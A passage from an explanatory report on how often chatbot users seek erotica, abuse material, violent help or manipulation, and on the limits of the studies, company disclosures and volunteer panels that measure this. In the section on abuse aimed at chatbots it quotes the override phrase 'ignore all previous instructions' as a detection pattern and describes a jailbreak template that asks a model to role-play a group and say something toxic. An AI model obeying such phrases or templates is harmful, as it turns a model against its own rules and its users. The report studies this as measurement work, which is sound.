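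Every feature in the table is more common among the popular characters, and obsessive attachment is twice as common. This suggests that users seek these features out. But characters that a service displays prominently will get more messages whatever they are like, so popularity doesn't only reflect users' tastes. The scrape also began from a list that left out some well-known characters. And a character's description provides the starting point for a conversation but doesn't show what users go on to say.

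### What people say in companion chats

The best source for the conversations themselves is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants had to be native English speakers who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Of the 1,131 people who completed the survey for $4, 237 also shared chats for another $20, providing 4,664 sessions with 464,687 messages.

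A language model summarised each session, and a second one sorted the summaries by theme. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0 percent of sessions, and "risky and dark" role-play, which covers illicit or taboo scenarios, in 30.7 percent. The most common theme was emotional and social support, at 80.3 percent. The themes overlap heavily, so a single session might count towards all three.

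These percentages are far higher than any in WildChat, partly because the sessions are long, averaging about 100 messages. Romance may make up much less than 68 percent of the messages.

The "risky and dark" theme is also more varied than its name suggests. In one published summary, the user trades insults with the chatbot and seems to be testing its limits. Another describes a love story that turns to killing. In a third, the user discusses making and selling methamphetamine and shares their own methods, which could be a confession or a scene borrowed from a television drama. The 30.7 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how common violent sexual role-play is, let alone criminal planning.

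Only 11.8 percent of the participants surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0 percent used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. Romance was also widespread in the chats of people who said they came mainly for entertainment. Many of these users may treat romantic role-play as an ongoing story in which they play a part.

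The donors differed even from other Character.AI users who take paid surveys. They were more willing than the other participants to tell chatbots personal things, and they reported lower well-being. They also chose which chats to donate and could black out passages. Lonely people may have been more inclined to donate, which would raise the share of romantic and emotional sessions. Embarrassment would lower that share, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

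### Harmless fantasy or a harmful habit?

There is a good case that most of this hurts nobody. The people involved are largely adults, the scenes are invented, and the text may never reach another reader. Dominant men and dangerous situations are common in popular romance, and someone can enjoy a story about a mafia boss without wanting a relationship with one. Some users also describe benefits. In the 2,078 Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, one user valued feeling loved and cared for, which they had never experienced offline. Another used role-play to rehearse situations that had once set off mental health crises, because nobody could get hurt. Complaints that Character.AI allowed too little sexual content were far more common than complaints that it allowed too much. Gupta and colleagues add that some of the fiction in WildChat may be social, requested by friends sharing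 a computer or by someone preparing a game.

Other users describe a habit they can't control. Several posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more a day on Character.AI. One had skipped classes to use it, and another, who averaged almost seven hours a day, had hoped to feel less lonely but ended up lonelier. We can't tell from these accounts how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately collected 830 posts about "addiction". Some of the people posting were glad of the habit, including one who said it had drawn them away from addictions that did actual harm.

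The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the worry about isolation. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. Those who named it reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity of use (a standardised coefficient of −0.48, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25). The result was similar when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions or from their chats. Heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being, so time spent doesn't fully explain the lower well-being among people seeking companionship.

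These findings come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether companion chats make people unhappy or unhappy people look for companions. The survey also groups people by whether they seek companionship, not by whether they read erotica, so a contented couple who write explicit stories together would not count as companionship users.

The fear that role-play makes coercion seem normal is reasonable, but there is even less evidence for it. Someone who plays through the same story a few hundred times, with patience always turning an abusive man into a loving one, might become slower to leave such a man in life. They might equally know all along that it is a story. Neither the character descriptions nor the donated chats show how people treat their partners, or what they tolerate from them, before and after months of role-play.

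Users also didn't ask for some of the coercion in these chats. Reddit users complained of characters that pushed family or friendship stories towards sex. One posted a screenshot of a character describing coercive sexual behaviour, which they had found distressing, and warned other readers that they might too. Readers can tell from a transcript whether the user or the character introduced this content, but not from a percentage for the whole session.

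But even a complete transcript often fits both readings. Two women might each restart the same mafia romance forty times in a month. One does it for half an hour before bed instead of reading a novel, while the other has stopped seeing her friends. Their logs could be identical, because a log doesn't record what the person would otherwise have done with the evening. Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers need to interview users, and Zhang and colleagues propose following people over time or randomly assigning some of them to use chatbots for companionship.

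### Sexual content involving minors

Sexual abuse material involving children is illegal, and the argument from private taste does not apply to it. The studies above do not reliably show how often people seek it. The explicit label that Gupta and colleagues used does not separate content about minors from content about adults. Some of the most common fan fiction in WildChat features high school characters, so the 57,724 explicit conversations may not all concern adults.

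Kieserman and colleagues found that, among descriptions of popular characters with a stated age, 21 percent included someone aged 13 to 17 and 4 percent included a child under 13. Many of these are presumably ordinary school stories written by or for teenagers, whom Character.AI allowed to use the site until it announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025. The researchers put descriptions that suggested intimacy between an adult and a minor in a separate "taboo" class. They also found a character described as a paedophile and reported it to the company, but it was still online several months later.

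The main official figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives companies' reports of child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline and passes them to the police. OpenAI's reports have risen steeply:

| Period | Reports from OpenAI | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
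| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The 2026 figures are from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the earlier ones are from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. According to Briefly, OpenAI reports both uploads and requests, so the total combines uploads of existing abuse photographs with requests for ChatGPT to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI says that several reports can concern the same user or item, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The totals alone don't show whether the rise comes from more offenders, more users overall, wider use of image uploads or better detection.

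The national figures need even more care. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division and, as NCMEC explains, concerned possible abuse material found in datasets for training AI. Those reports didn't involve users asking chatbots for anything, so the 2025 total doesn't show a comparable rise in people using chatbots to produce abuse material. Amazon's own count for the year is 1,120,171 reports of suspected material, compared with 26,500 of confirmed material.

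Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, still around six times the previous year's total. They are a small part of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received that year, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Not all of them concern AI-generated images. The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", and a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) found through interviews that companies mean different things when they tick it.

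## How common are violent, manipulative and abusive interactions?

Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreat the chatbot in about 0.9 percent of their messages in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. In most of these messages, the user is trying to get around the chatbot's rules or wants something sexual, and only a minority contain insults or threats. There is no such estimate for violent plans or for requests for help manipulating other people. Companies have begun to disclose how often they report users to the police and to describe scammers and propagandists they have banned, but nobody has published what share of all requests these cases make up.

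### Abuse aimed at the chatbot

In 2008, long before ChatGPT, researchers were already writing about people mistreating robots and "social agents". A decade later, others studied the sexual harassment of voice assistants such as Alexa and often found that users directed gendered abuse at assistants with a female persona.

Zeng and colleagues studied 777,453 conversations with 25 models, containing almost 1.5 million user turns, far more than the early studies had. They used two detectors, the dataset's moderation flags and their own list of word patterns. The list has eight categories and includes phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" for jailbreaks and "you are useless" for insults. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read a sample of the matches in each category and judged whether the user was really doing what the category describes. The last column below is roughly the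 product of the other two.

| Word-pattern category | User turns matched | Precision | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Demanding speech | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Pressing for sexual content | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.32% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 30.0% | 0.03% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 49.3% | 0.01% |
| Hate based on identity | 0.010% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |
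| False claims of authority | 0.002% | 39.1% | under 0.001% |

Profanity is the most common match, but only about one match in nine is a user swearing at the chatbot. People also swear in stories and paste in text that contains swearing. The patterns for demanding speech often match harmless instructions to answer "yes or no".

At least one detector fired on 4.96 percent of user turns and in 6.82 percent of conversations. That total includes every message with a sexual or violent flag, whether or not the user was mistreating anything. For a narrower estimate, Zeng and colleagues kept the word patterns but used only the moderation flags for harassment and hate, which reduced the total to 3.00 percent. They then corrected for false alarms:

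- 28,515 turns matched only the word patterns, with a precision of 39.5 percent.
- 13,244 turns had only a harassment or hate flag, with a precision of 8.1 percent.
- 3,240 turns had both, with a precision of 35.0 percent.

This leaves about 13,500 turns, or 0.90 percent.

Even that figure covers much more than most people would call abuse. The sexual patterns match phrases such as "write me an erotic story", so a polite request for erotica can count as mistreatment. Profanity, insults and threats together make up only about 0.13 percent of user turns. Adding turns aimed at the chatbot that were flagged as harassment but missed by the patterns brings the total to about 0.2 percent, or one in 500. The number of people involved may be smaller still, because the 6,403 turns that matched a jailbreak pattern contain only 2,199 different texts.

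The detectors also missed some mistreatment. One of the researchers read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found four that should have counted, all of them attempts to get role-play or forbidden content rather than simple insults. Twenty-nine turns from one part of the dataset are far too few to conclude that the same proportion holds throughout the log, which would put the true rate well above 10 percent. The result mainly shows that the 0.90 percent estimate could be too low as well as too high. The human check on Claude's judgments covered profanity but not jailbreaks or sexual requests, which make up most of the estimate.

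### Why the two detectors disagree

Only 7 percent of the user turns that either detector flagged were flagged by both. The detectors agree on 97 percent of all user turns, but only because both leave nearly all of them unflagged. If each had flagged as many turns as it did, but at random, they would have agreed almost as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

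The word patterns and the content classifier disagree because they detect different things. The word patterns catch jailbreaks, which a content classifier often misses. Most of the messages that only the classifier flagged were requests for toxic text, which is why the precision is just 8.1 percent. In one common template in the log, the user tells the chatbot to imagine that it belongs to some group and say something toxic.

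Requiring both detectors to flag a message helps, but only 35 percent of the messages that both flagged were hostile to the chatbot. Most of the others were erotica or role-play with a lot of swearing.

Jailbreaks and insults also tend to come at different points in a conversation. The patterns for jailbreaks and other pressure matched 1.14 percent of opening messages but only 0.53 percent of second ones, which suggests that many people arrive with a prepared text. In conversations with at least twelve user turns, matches for profanity, insults, threats and hate rose from 0.53 percent at the second turn to 1.25 percent at the twelfth, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to growing frustration. Since most profanity matches are false alarms, some of the rise could also come from stories that get cruder.

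### Why some models receive more abuse

The share of conversations in which a user's messages were flagged for harassment or hate ranges from 0.54 percent for Claude 1 to 7.21 percent for FastChat-T5-3B, a small open model. To test whether bad models provoke their users, Zeng and colleagues looked separately at opening messages, which people send before the model has replied. Rates varied more between models for opening messages (0.20 to 7.03 percent) than for messages that followed a reply (0.34 to 2.26 percent).

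Most of the thirteenfold difference was therefore present from the start. This points to a selection effect, where the difference comes from who chooses to use each model rather than how the model behaves. Some of the spread in opening messages came from people reusing prompts, but a fifteenfold difference remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

Based on the precision figures above, only about 13 percent of the harassment and hate flags mark messages aimed at the chatbot. The comparison therefore mainly shows that people who want toxic text, such as racist jokes, are much more common on some models than on others.

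A model's behaviour could still influence opening messages, because someone who got what they wanted from a model might come back with a similar request. That would look like selection even though the model's earlier replies had encouraged the request. The website also offered blind comparisons, in which visitors couldn't choose the models, and the dataset doesn't mark which conversations came from these comparisons.

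### What happens after an apology

Users are more likely to be hostile right after the chatbot apologises. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 pairs of a chatbot reply and the user's next message. The word patterns for hostility matched 3.16 percent of messages that followed an apology and 1.66 percent of those that followed other replies. The harassment and hate flags marked 1.73 percent of messages after an apology and 0.64 percent of the rest. Hostility was more common after an apology in 20 of the 23 models with enough data.

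The simplest explanation is that chatbots apologise when something has gone wrong. A programmer whose code has just failed for the third time might be just as angry without the "I'm sorry". Users who are already hostile may also receive more apologies. The association weakened when Zeng and colleagues accounted for whether the user's previous message had been hostile. The odds of a hostile message were still 1.25 times as high after an apology when measured by word patterns, and 1.64 times as high when measured by moderation flags.

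The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Apologies often come with refusals, but excluding refusals did not weaken the association, and excluding every conversation with a jailbreak hardly changed it. The association became stronger when they left out three unreliable categories of word patterns. One of these included "stop apologizing", which could have helped create the association because people rarely write it unless the chatbot has apologised.

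Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies make matters worse. In a sample they checked, 57 percent of genuine apologies came with a refusal or without a real answer. A user who has pointed out the same mistake twice may find another apology more irritating than an attempt to fix it. That is plausible, but researchers can't use the log to separate the effect of the apology from that of the failure behind it. They could do so with an experiment that gives users equally good answers with and without an apology.

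The comparison between models gives the opposite result. Models that apologise more receive less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models. Both findings can be true. Suppose that a polite model attracts calm users, a crude model attracts people who want to provoke it, and each gives 10,000 replies:

- The polite model apologises 2,000 times. Hostile messages follow 2 percent of the apologies (40) and 1 percent of the other replies (80), for a total of 120.
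- The crude model apologises 200 times. Hostile messages follow 6 percent of the apologies (12) and 3 percent of the other replies (294), for a total of 306.

On both models, a hostile message is twice as likely after an apology as after any other reply. The polite model still receives less than half as much hostility as the other because its users are calmer to begin with. A company that looked only at the totals might make its chatbot apologise more, but neither comparison shows that this would make users less hostile.

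Some newer assistants end the conversation after sustained abuse. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so in 62 of 384 scripted conversations in English and Chinese.

### Violent stories, curiosity, threats and plans

A man who asks "How could he poison her without anyone noticing?" might be writing a detective story, might have just watched a documentary about a real case, or might want to kill his wife. A moderation classifier could give the question the same score in all three cases.

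OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) distinguishes fictional, historical, political and personal talk about violence from talk that may be dangerous, but gives no rates for them. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.9 percent of conversations are flagged for violence, but the flag does not separate these kinds of talk, and nobody has published a reliable breakdown.

Most of the violent content in chatbot logs is probably fiction. Fiction makes up 71 percent of the English WildChat conversations that classifiers labelled toxic, and 22 percent of the most popular English-language characters on Character.AI involve violence or abuse. But neither figure measures how common violent fiction is, because most of the flagged WildChat material is sexual and a character's description doesn't show what users ask for.

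No one has published a rate for curiosity about violence either. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026), a South Korean summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the number of ChatGPT queries about biological weapons and toxic substances since the summer of 2025 in the hundreds. Some of the answers were reportedly detailed enough for someone with a high-school education to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police. A few hundred queries would be a minute share of ChatGPT's traffic, and the count doesn't separate people planning a poisoning from worried parents or novelists, who can ask exactly the same questions.

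OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would no longer reconstruct past mass attacks or explain how the attackers obtained their weapons. The rule applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a historian will get the same limited answer as someone who wants to copy the attack. Users will still be able to ask about warning signs and the effects on victims, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

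The only published rate for threats covers those against the chatbot, which appear in about one in 9,000 user turns after correction for false alarms. The patterns used to detect them include "shut up" and "I'll delete you". These patterns were not designed to find threats against people, and there is no reliable rate for those from any usage log.

Planning is the rarest of the four, and the evidence is mainly individual cases. The South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old man in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she often visited, and he talked about waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The details about her routine make this look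 much more like a plan than an outburst, although he also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, which his lawyer said was untrue.

### What companies tell the police

OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may inform the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

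OpenAI's automated systems scan for possible violations, and trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to someone else. Estimating how common violent planning is would require knowing how many conversations enter this process, how many the staff judge to be serious and how many the scan misses.

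OpenAI has disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The announcement did not include the number of conversations behind the referrals, the number of arrests that followed or a comparison with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users in the quarter. The figure covers only cases that OpenAI reported to the police, and the number of people who discuss violent plans could be much larger.

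OpenAI seems to have made far fewer referrals in the past. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises another *Wall Street Journal* report, puts the typical number at 15 to 30 a year. A rate of 200 a quarter would be at least 25 times as high. Violent planning is very unlikely to have increased that much, and OpenAI is known to have changed its rules.

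Those rules came to public attention after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police allege an 18-year-old killed eight people there. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had detected and banned the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers had considered a referral but found no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, which no longer require a user to mention a target, method and time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the new rules.

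The same conversations would therefore not have added to the number of referrals in 2025, but they would today. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, so the number of banned accounts would not have been a reliable count of dangerous people either.

Staffing may also limit the number of referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. If reviewers see only some of what the scan finds, hiring more of them could increase referrals even if what users write stays the same.

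A referral also doesn't prove that the user was dangerous. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son with ChatGPT over two months. Police held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show whether the messages were part of a story, or whether a particular detail came first from the farmer or from ChatGPT.

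There is even less information about other companies. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) counts two occasions within six weeks when Anthropic reported Claude conversations to the police. In one, a user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports, so the two could be a small part of what the company found or nearly all of it.

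Two other OpenAI figures do not show how common violent conversations are. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but these come from authorities, not from a scan of conversations. OpenAI also reports that safe responses in its tests of "harm-to-others" cases improved by 52 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant, but those tests measure how the model handles selected cases, not how often users write about violence.

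In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that companies should have to report violent threats instead of regulating themselves. A common reporting rule would make the companies' counts easier to compare. It could also lead them to report more people who were only venting or writing fiction, because they would face a legal penalty for missing a threat.

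OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It could provide the first real rate for violent threats or plans, but only if OpenAI publishes the number of conversations it scanned and an estimate of its detectors' errors. The company has not committed to publishing either.

### Why requests to manipulate people are so hard to count

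The same request to a chatbot can be for help with a difficult message or with a fraud, depending on facts the chatbot can't see. For example, a user who asks, "Make this sound warmer, and mention that I need the money by Friday," may be writing to her brother about a real hospital bill. Another user might send the same request while pretending to be in love with a widower he has never met.

Manipulation is the least measured of the categories. A classifier can usually recognise a sex scene or a stabbing from the words alone, while a request to deceive or pressure somebody often looks like ordinary writing help. There is no base rate for such requests, either among chatbot users in general or in any of the large public datasets.

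Companies' reports on misuse show that manipulative requests can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. One network made contact with a stranger by replying to their Facebook post with a comment about golf. Such a comment contains nothing for a content filter to catch, and helping people write better English is among the most useful things a chatbot does. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that other accounts posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials.

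Requests that support political manipulation can look like office work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations, which looks like a normal request unless one understands what the operations were.

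Investigators often need evidence from outside the chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts, which alone would not have revealed everything it found: a website with copied academic work, a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia, and attempts to hide where the operators came from.

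These reports show that people use chatbots to deceive others, sometimes on a large scale. They can't be used to estimate what share of chatbot use involves deception, because OpenAI selects the cases and doesn't compare them with a random sample of conversations. They also concentrate on organised fraud and propaganda, so a man who wants three friendly messages to wear down his former wife is unlikely to appear in them. Private requests like his may well be more common than influence operations.

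The manipulation category in the study by Zeng and colleagues covers attempts to manipulate the chatbot, so even a perfect version would miss the man writing to his former wife. Its patterns are meant to find users who claim false authority to get an answer, for example by saying that they work for OpenAI or need the information as a doctor. Some users who say they are doctors are presumably telling the truth. The patterns produced only 23 matches to label in almost 1.5 million user turns, and Claude accepted nine of them, a precision of 39.1 percent.

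The *sharetrawl* collection comes closer, where 2.8 percent of scored conversations have a deception label. But that label can also reflect something false in the chatbot's reply. Replies that distort a user's judgment are a different problem from users asking for help deceiving someone else. People who want such help also have good reason not to publish the chat.

Newer classifiers, such as the *HRGuard* filter for harmful requests about relationships, may help estimate how common such requests are. Researchers would first have to run the filter on a representative log and measure its errors there, because even a good classifier can greatly overestimate how common something rare is. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of innocent requests. Among 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative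 ones and 1,998 innocent ones. The flagged share would be 2.1 percent, about 21 times the true rate.

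## What do company reports and volunteer panels show about ordinary users?

The United Nations University's summary of a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues reports that 1.9 percent of messages to ChatGPT concern relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent are games or role-play. These shares are much smaller than those of role-play and erotica in WildChat or on OpenRouter, and they describe a far larger and more ordinary group of users. However, neither figure measures sexual content, and OpenAI's usage data contain no other figure that does.

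### How OpenAI sorts messages

Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled 1.58 million user messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, all on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the figure as 1.5 million conversations, apparently a mistake for messages. A language model assigned each message one of 24 labels, using the earlier part of the conversation as context.

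OpenAI has published the model's instructions, which include sample messages for each label:

- "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as games and role-play, and so does a discussion with a Klingon.
- A message about an angry wife counts as relationships and personal reflection. So does a question about how to celebrate a tenth anniversary, or the news of a promotion.
- Poems and stories count as fiction, which is part of a larger "writing" topic. A love scene between two vampires would presumably go here.
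- Birthday cards and apologies to the boss count as personal writing. The man who wants three friendly messages to wear down his former partner would probably go here too.

The published percentages for ChatGPT use have no label for sexual, violent or abusive content, so they don't show what share of the stories people request is pornographic.

UNU puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 0.4 percent is about 10 million messages. The number of people is harder to estimate, because someone who sends fifty messages in one role-play is counted fifty times.

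### What had changed by September 2026

OpenAI now releases usage data regularly. The release of October 2026 is based on a million messages a month from adult users, from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files and found large changes:

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
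| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

People now use ChatGPT much more for their private lives, but these data don't show whether they also use it more for role-play. The data combine detailed labels into seven topics, and the topic "self-expression" includes small talk and relationships as well as games and role-play. That whole topic made up 7.5 percent of messages in an earlier release, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* uses for comparison. Requests for sexual pictures, if there are any, would be counted among the images.

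According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the sample includes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but not company accounts. Rijo adds that OpenAI leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let the company train models on their chats. People who write erotica with ChatGPT have an obvious reason to refuse, so the sample may underrepresent erotica compared with uses such as recipes or homework. The published data are not enough to estimate the size of any such gap.

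### Emotional and sexual use of Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that romantic and sexual role-play makes up less than 0.1 percent of conversations. Companionship and all role-play together account for less than 0.5 percent. Anthropic counts 2.9 percent of conversations as "affective", a category that also includes counselling, coaching and advice on dealing with other people.

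The sample consisted of 4,459,238 conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans, chosen at random from thirteen days in April 2025. Claude's users must be adults. A Claude model sorted the conversations, and Anthropic removed those mainly about producing content, such as blog posts, stories and fictional dialogues. It kept the affective conversations among the rest, except role-plays with fewer than four messages from the user. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 percent of the sample.

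Both exclusions remove sexual requests. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives "non-interactive fictional stories" as an example of content production, so the vampires' love scene would be excluded, however explicit. The four-message rule removes people who asked for a sexual role-play, got a refusal and left. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content and says the low figure reflects Claude's training to discourage such role-play. The figure is therefore much stronger evidence of how much sexual role-play takes place on Claude than of how many people want it.

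Anthropic reasonably excluded stories, because the study was meant to cover people's emotional conversations with Claude. In pilot tests on WildChat, requests for fiction, advertisements and sample reports made up much of what the model classified as affective. The exclusion is a problem only when someone quotes the 0.1 percent as the share of Claude users who want erotica.

That number is also uncertain. Three people labelled 100 conversations by hand, and Claude's label for the type of conversation agreed with theirs 84 percent of the time. If sexual role-play occurs in one conversation in 1,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that a random sample of 100 contains none. The check therefore can't show how often Claude recognises sexual role-play.

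Anthropic also reports that power users did not drive its results, since no category had more than 1.15 conversations per user. This evidence is weak because sampling could hide heavy users. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in fifty, a person who had fifty role-plays in those two weeks would typically appear once. Anthropic warns in the appendix that power users may well exist.

Anthropic found that Claude resists what users say or ask for in less than 10 percent of supportive conversations. But it left role-play out of that analysis because there were too few cases, so the analysis doesn't give a refusal rate for sexual role-play.

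### People in distress

According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in any given week, 0.15 percent of its users express suicidal intent, 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

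None of this is demand for harmful content. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die may be asking for help, or not asking for anything, and it would be a serious mistake to count them among people who request violent content. Emotional attachment is more relevant because some people who want a romantic companion will become attached to the chatbot. But others enjoy the role-play without becoming attached, and people can also grow attached to a chatbot they use only for advice.

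These figures are also shares of users in a week rather than shares of messages, so one can't compare the 0.15 percent with the 1.9 percent of messages about relationships and conclude that relationships are thirteen times as common.

### Why does an internal OpenAI document say 15 percent?

Users seek life advice in about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*. The newspaper described the document on November 29, 2026, and *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises its report. OpenAI has not published the figure.

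Nearly half of 15 percent is about 7 percent of conversations, compared with 1.9 percent of messages in the 2025 study. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The *Times* follows a man in his twenties who has ChatGPT polish his dating profile, interpret messages from the women he meets and draft appeals against his ban from the dating app Hinge. Under the 2025 labels, the profile would count as editing and the appeals as personal writing. Only his questions about the messages would clearly count as relationships, though one could reasonably call all three life advice.

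Counting conversations instead of messages can also change the share, in a direction that depends on how conversations are classified. Conversations about relationships tend to be long, averaging almost three turns in the Australian part of WildChat, compared with 1.35 for translation. Long conversations make up a larger share of messages than of conversations, so if each conversation had one main topic, counting conversations should make relationships look rarer. The share would rise if a conversation counted whenever any part of it sought advice. For example, if people held 100 conversations of ten messages each, and seven of them included two messages about a partner, relationships would account for 1.4 percent of messages but come up in 7 percent of conversations.

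Some of the increase is probably real, since private use has grown much faster than work use. But growth alone is unlikely to have raised the share for relationships from 1.9 to 7 percent. In the earlier OpenAI release, the whole self-expression topic was only 7.5 percent, including greetings and games. Unless relationship messages became much more common very recently, most of the difference must come from how OpenAI defined and counted life advice.

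According to the University of Michigan, Anthropic found that people sought personal advice in about 6 percent of a million Claude conversations, and that 12 percent of these concerned relationships. Relationship advice therefore made up about 0.7 percent of all conversations, roughly a tenth of what the OpenAI document suggests for ChatGPT. Claude's users may be that different, since most of them come for work. But the comparison is rough, because the OpenAI figure also includes interpersonal problems of all kinds, which could cover a quarrel with a colleague.

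Most people who want advice about a partner have an ordinary problem. Some of these conversations must include requests for help pressuring or deceiving a partner, but the document, as described, gives no number for them. Its warnings are about ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI's model behaviour team found could inflame a user's emotions and give definite answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?"

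### Two panels of volunteers

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an independent check on the company reports. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations with researchers from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover the 65,689 adults among them and 3.4 million conversations, or about 52 per person, roughly one a week. These people are much more typical users than those who requested thousands of stories in WildChat.

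The researchers used a language model to classify the user's side of each conversation by its main subject, from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common, at 10.2 percent. When they instead used a classifier to check every conversation for health, and included emotional support, the share rose to 22 percent. This increase came from the change in method, since the users' questions were the same, and something similar may have happened with life advice at OpenAI.

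Emotional support made up 20 percent of those health conversations, or about 4.4 percent of all conversations. That is more than twice the 1.9 percent that OpenAI's study found for relationships and personal reflection, but the categories and units differ.

The project's featured reports cover health, emotional support and politics, and none gives a figure for sexual or companion use. A conversation with an AI girlfriend could fall under another subject or in the category for unclear and unlisted subjects. A separate label for erotica, applied like the one for health, would be very informative, though it might undercount such use because people who ask for erotica may be less willing to join a panel that shares their chats.

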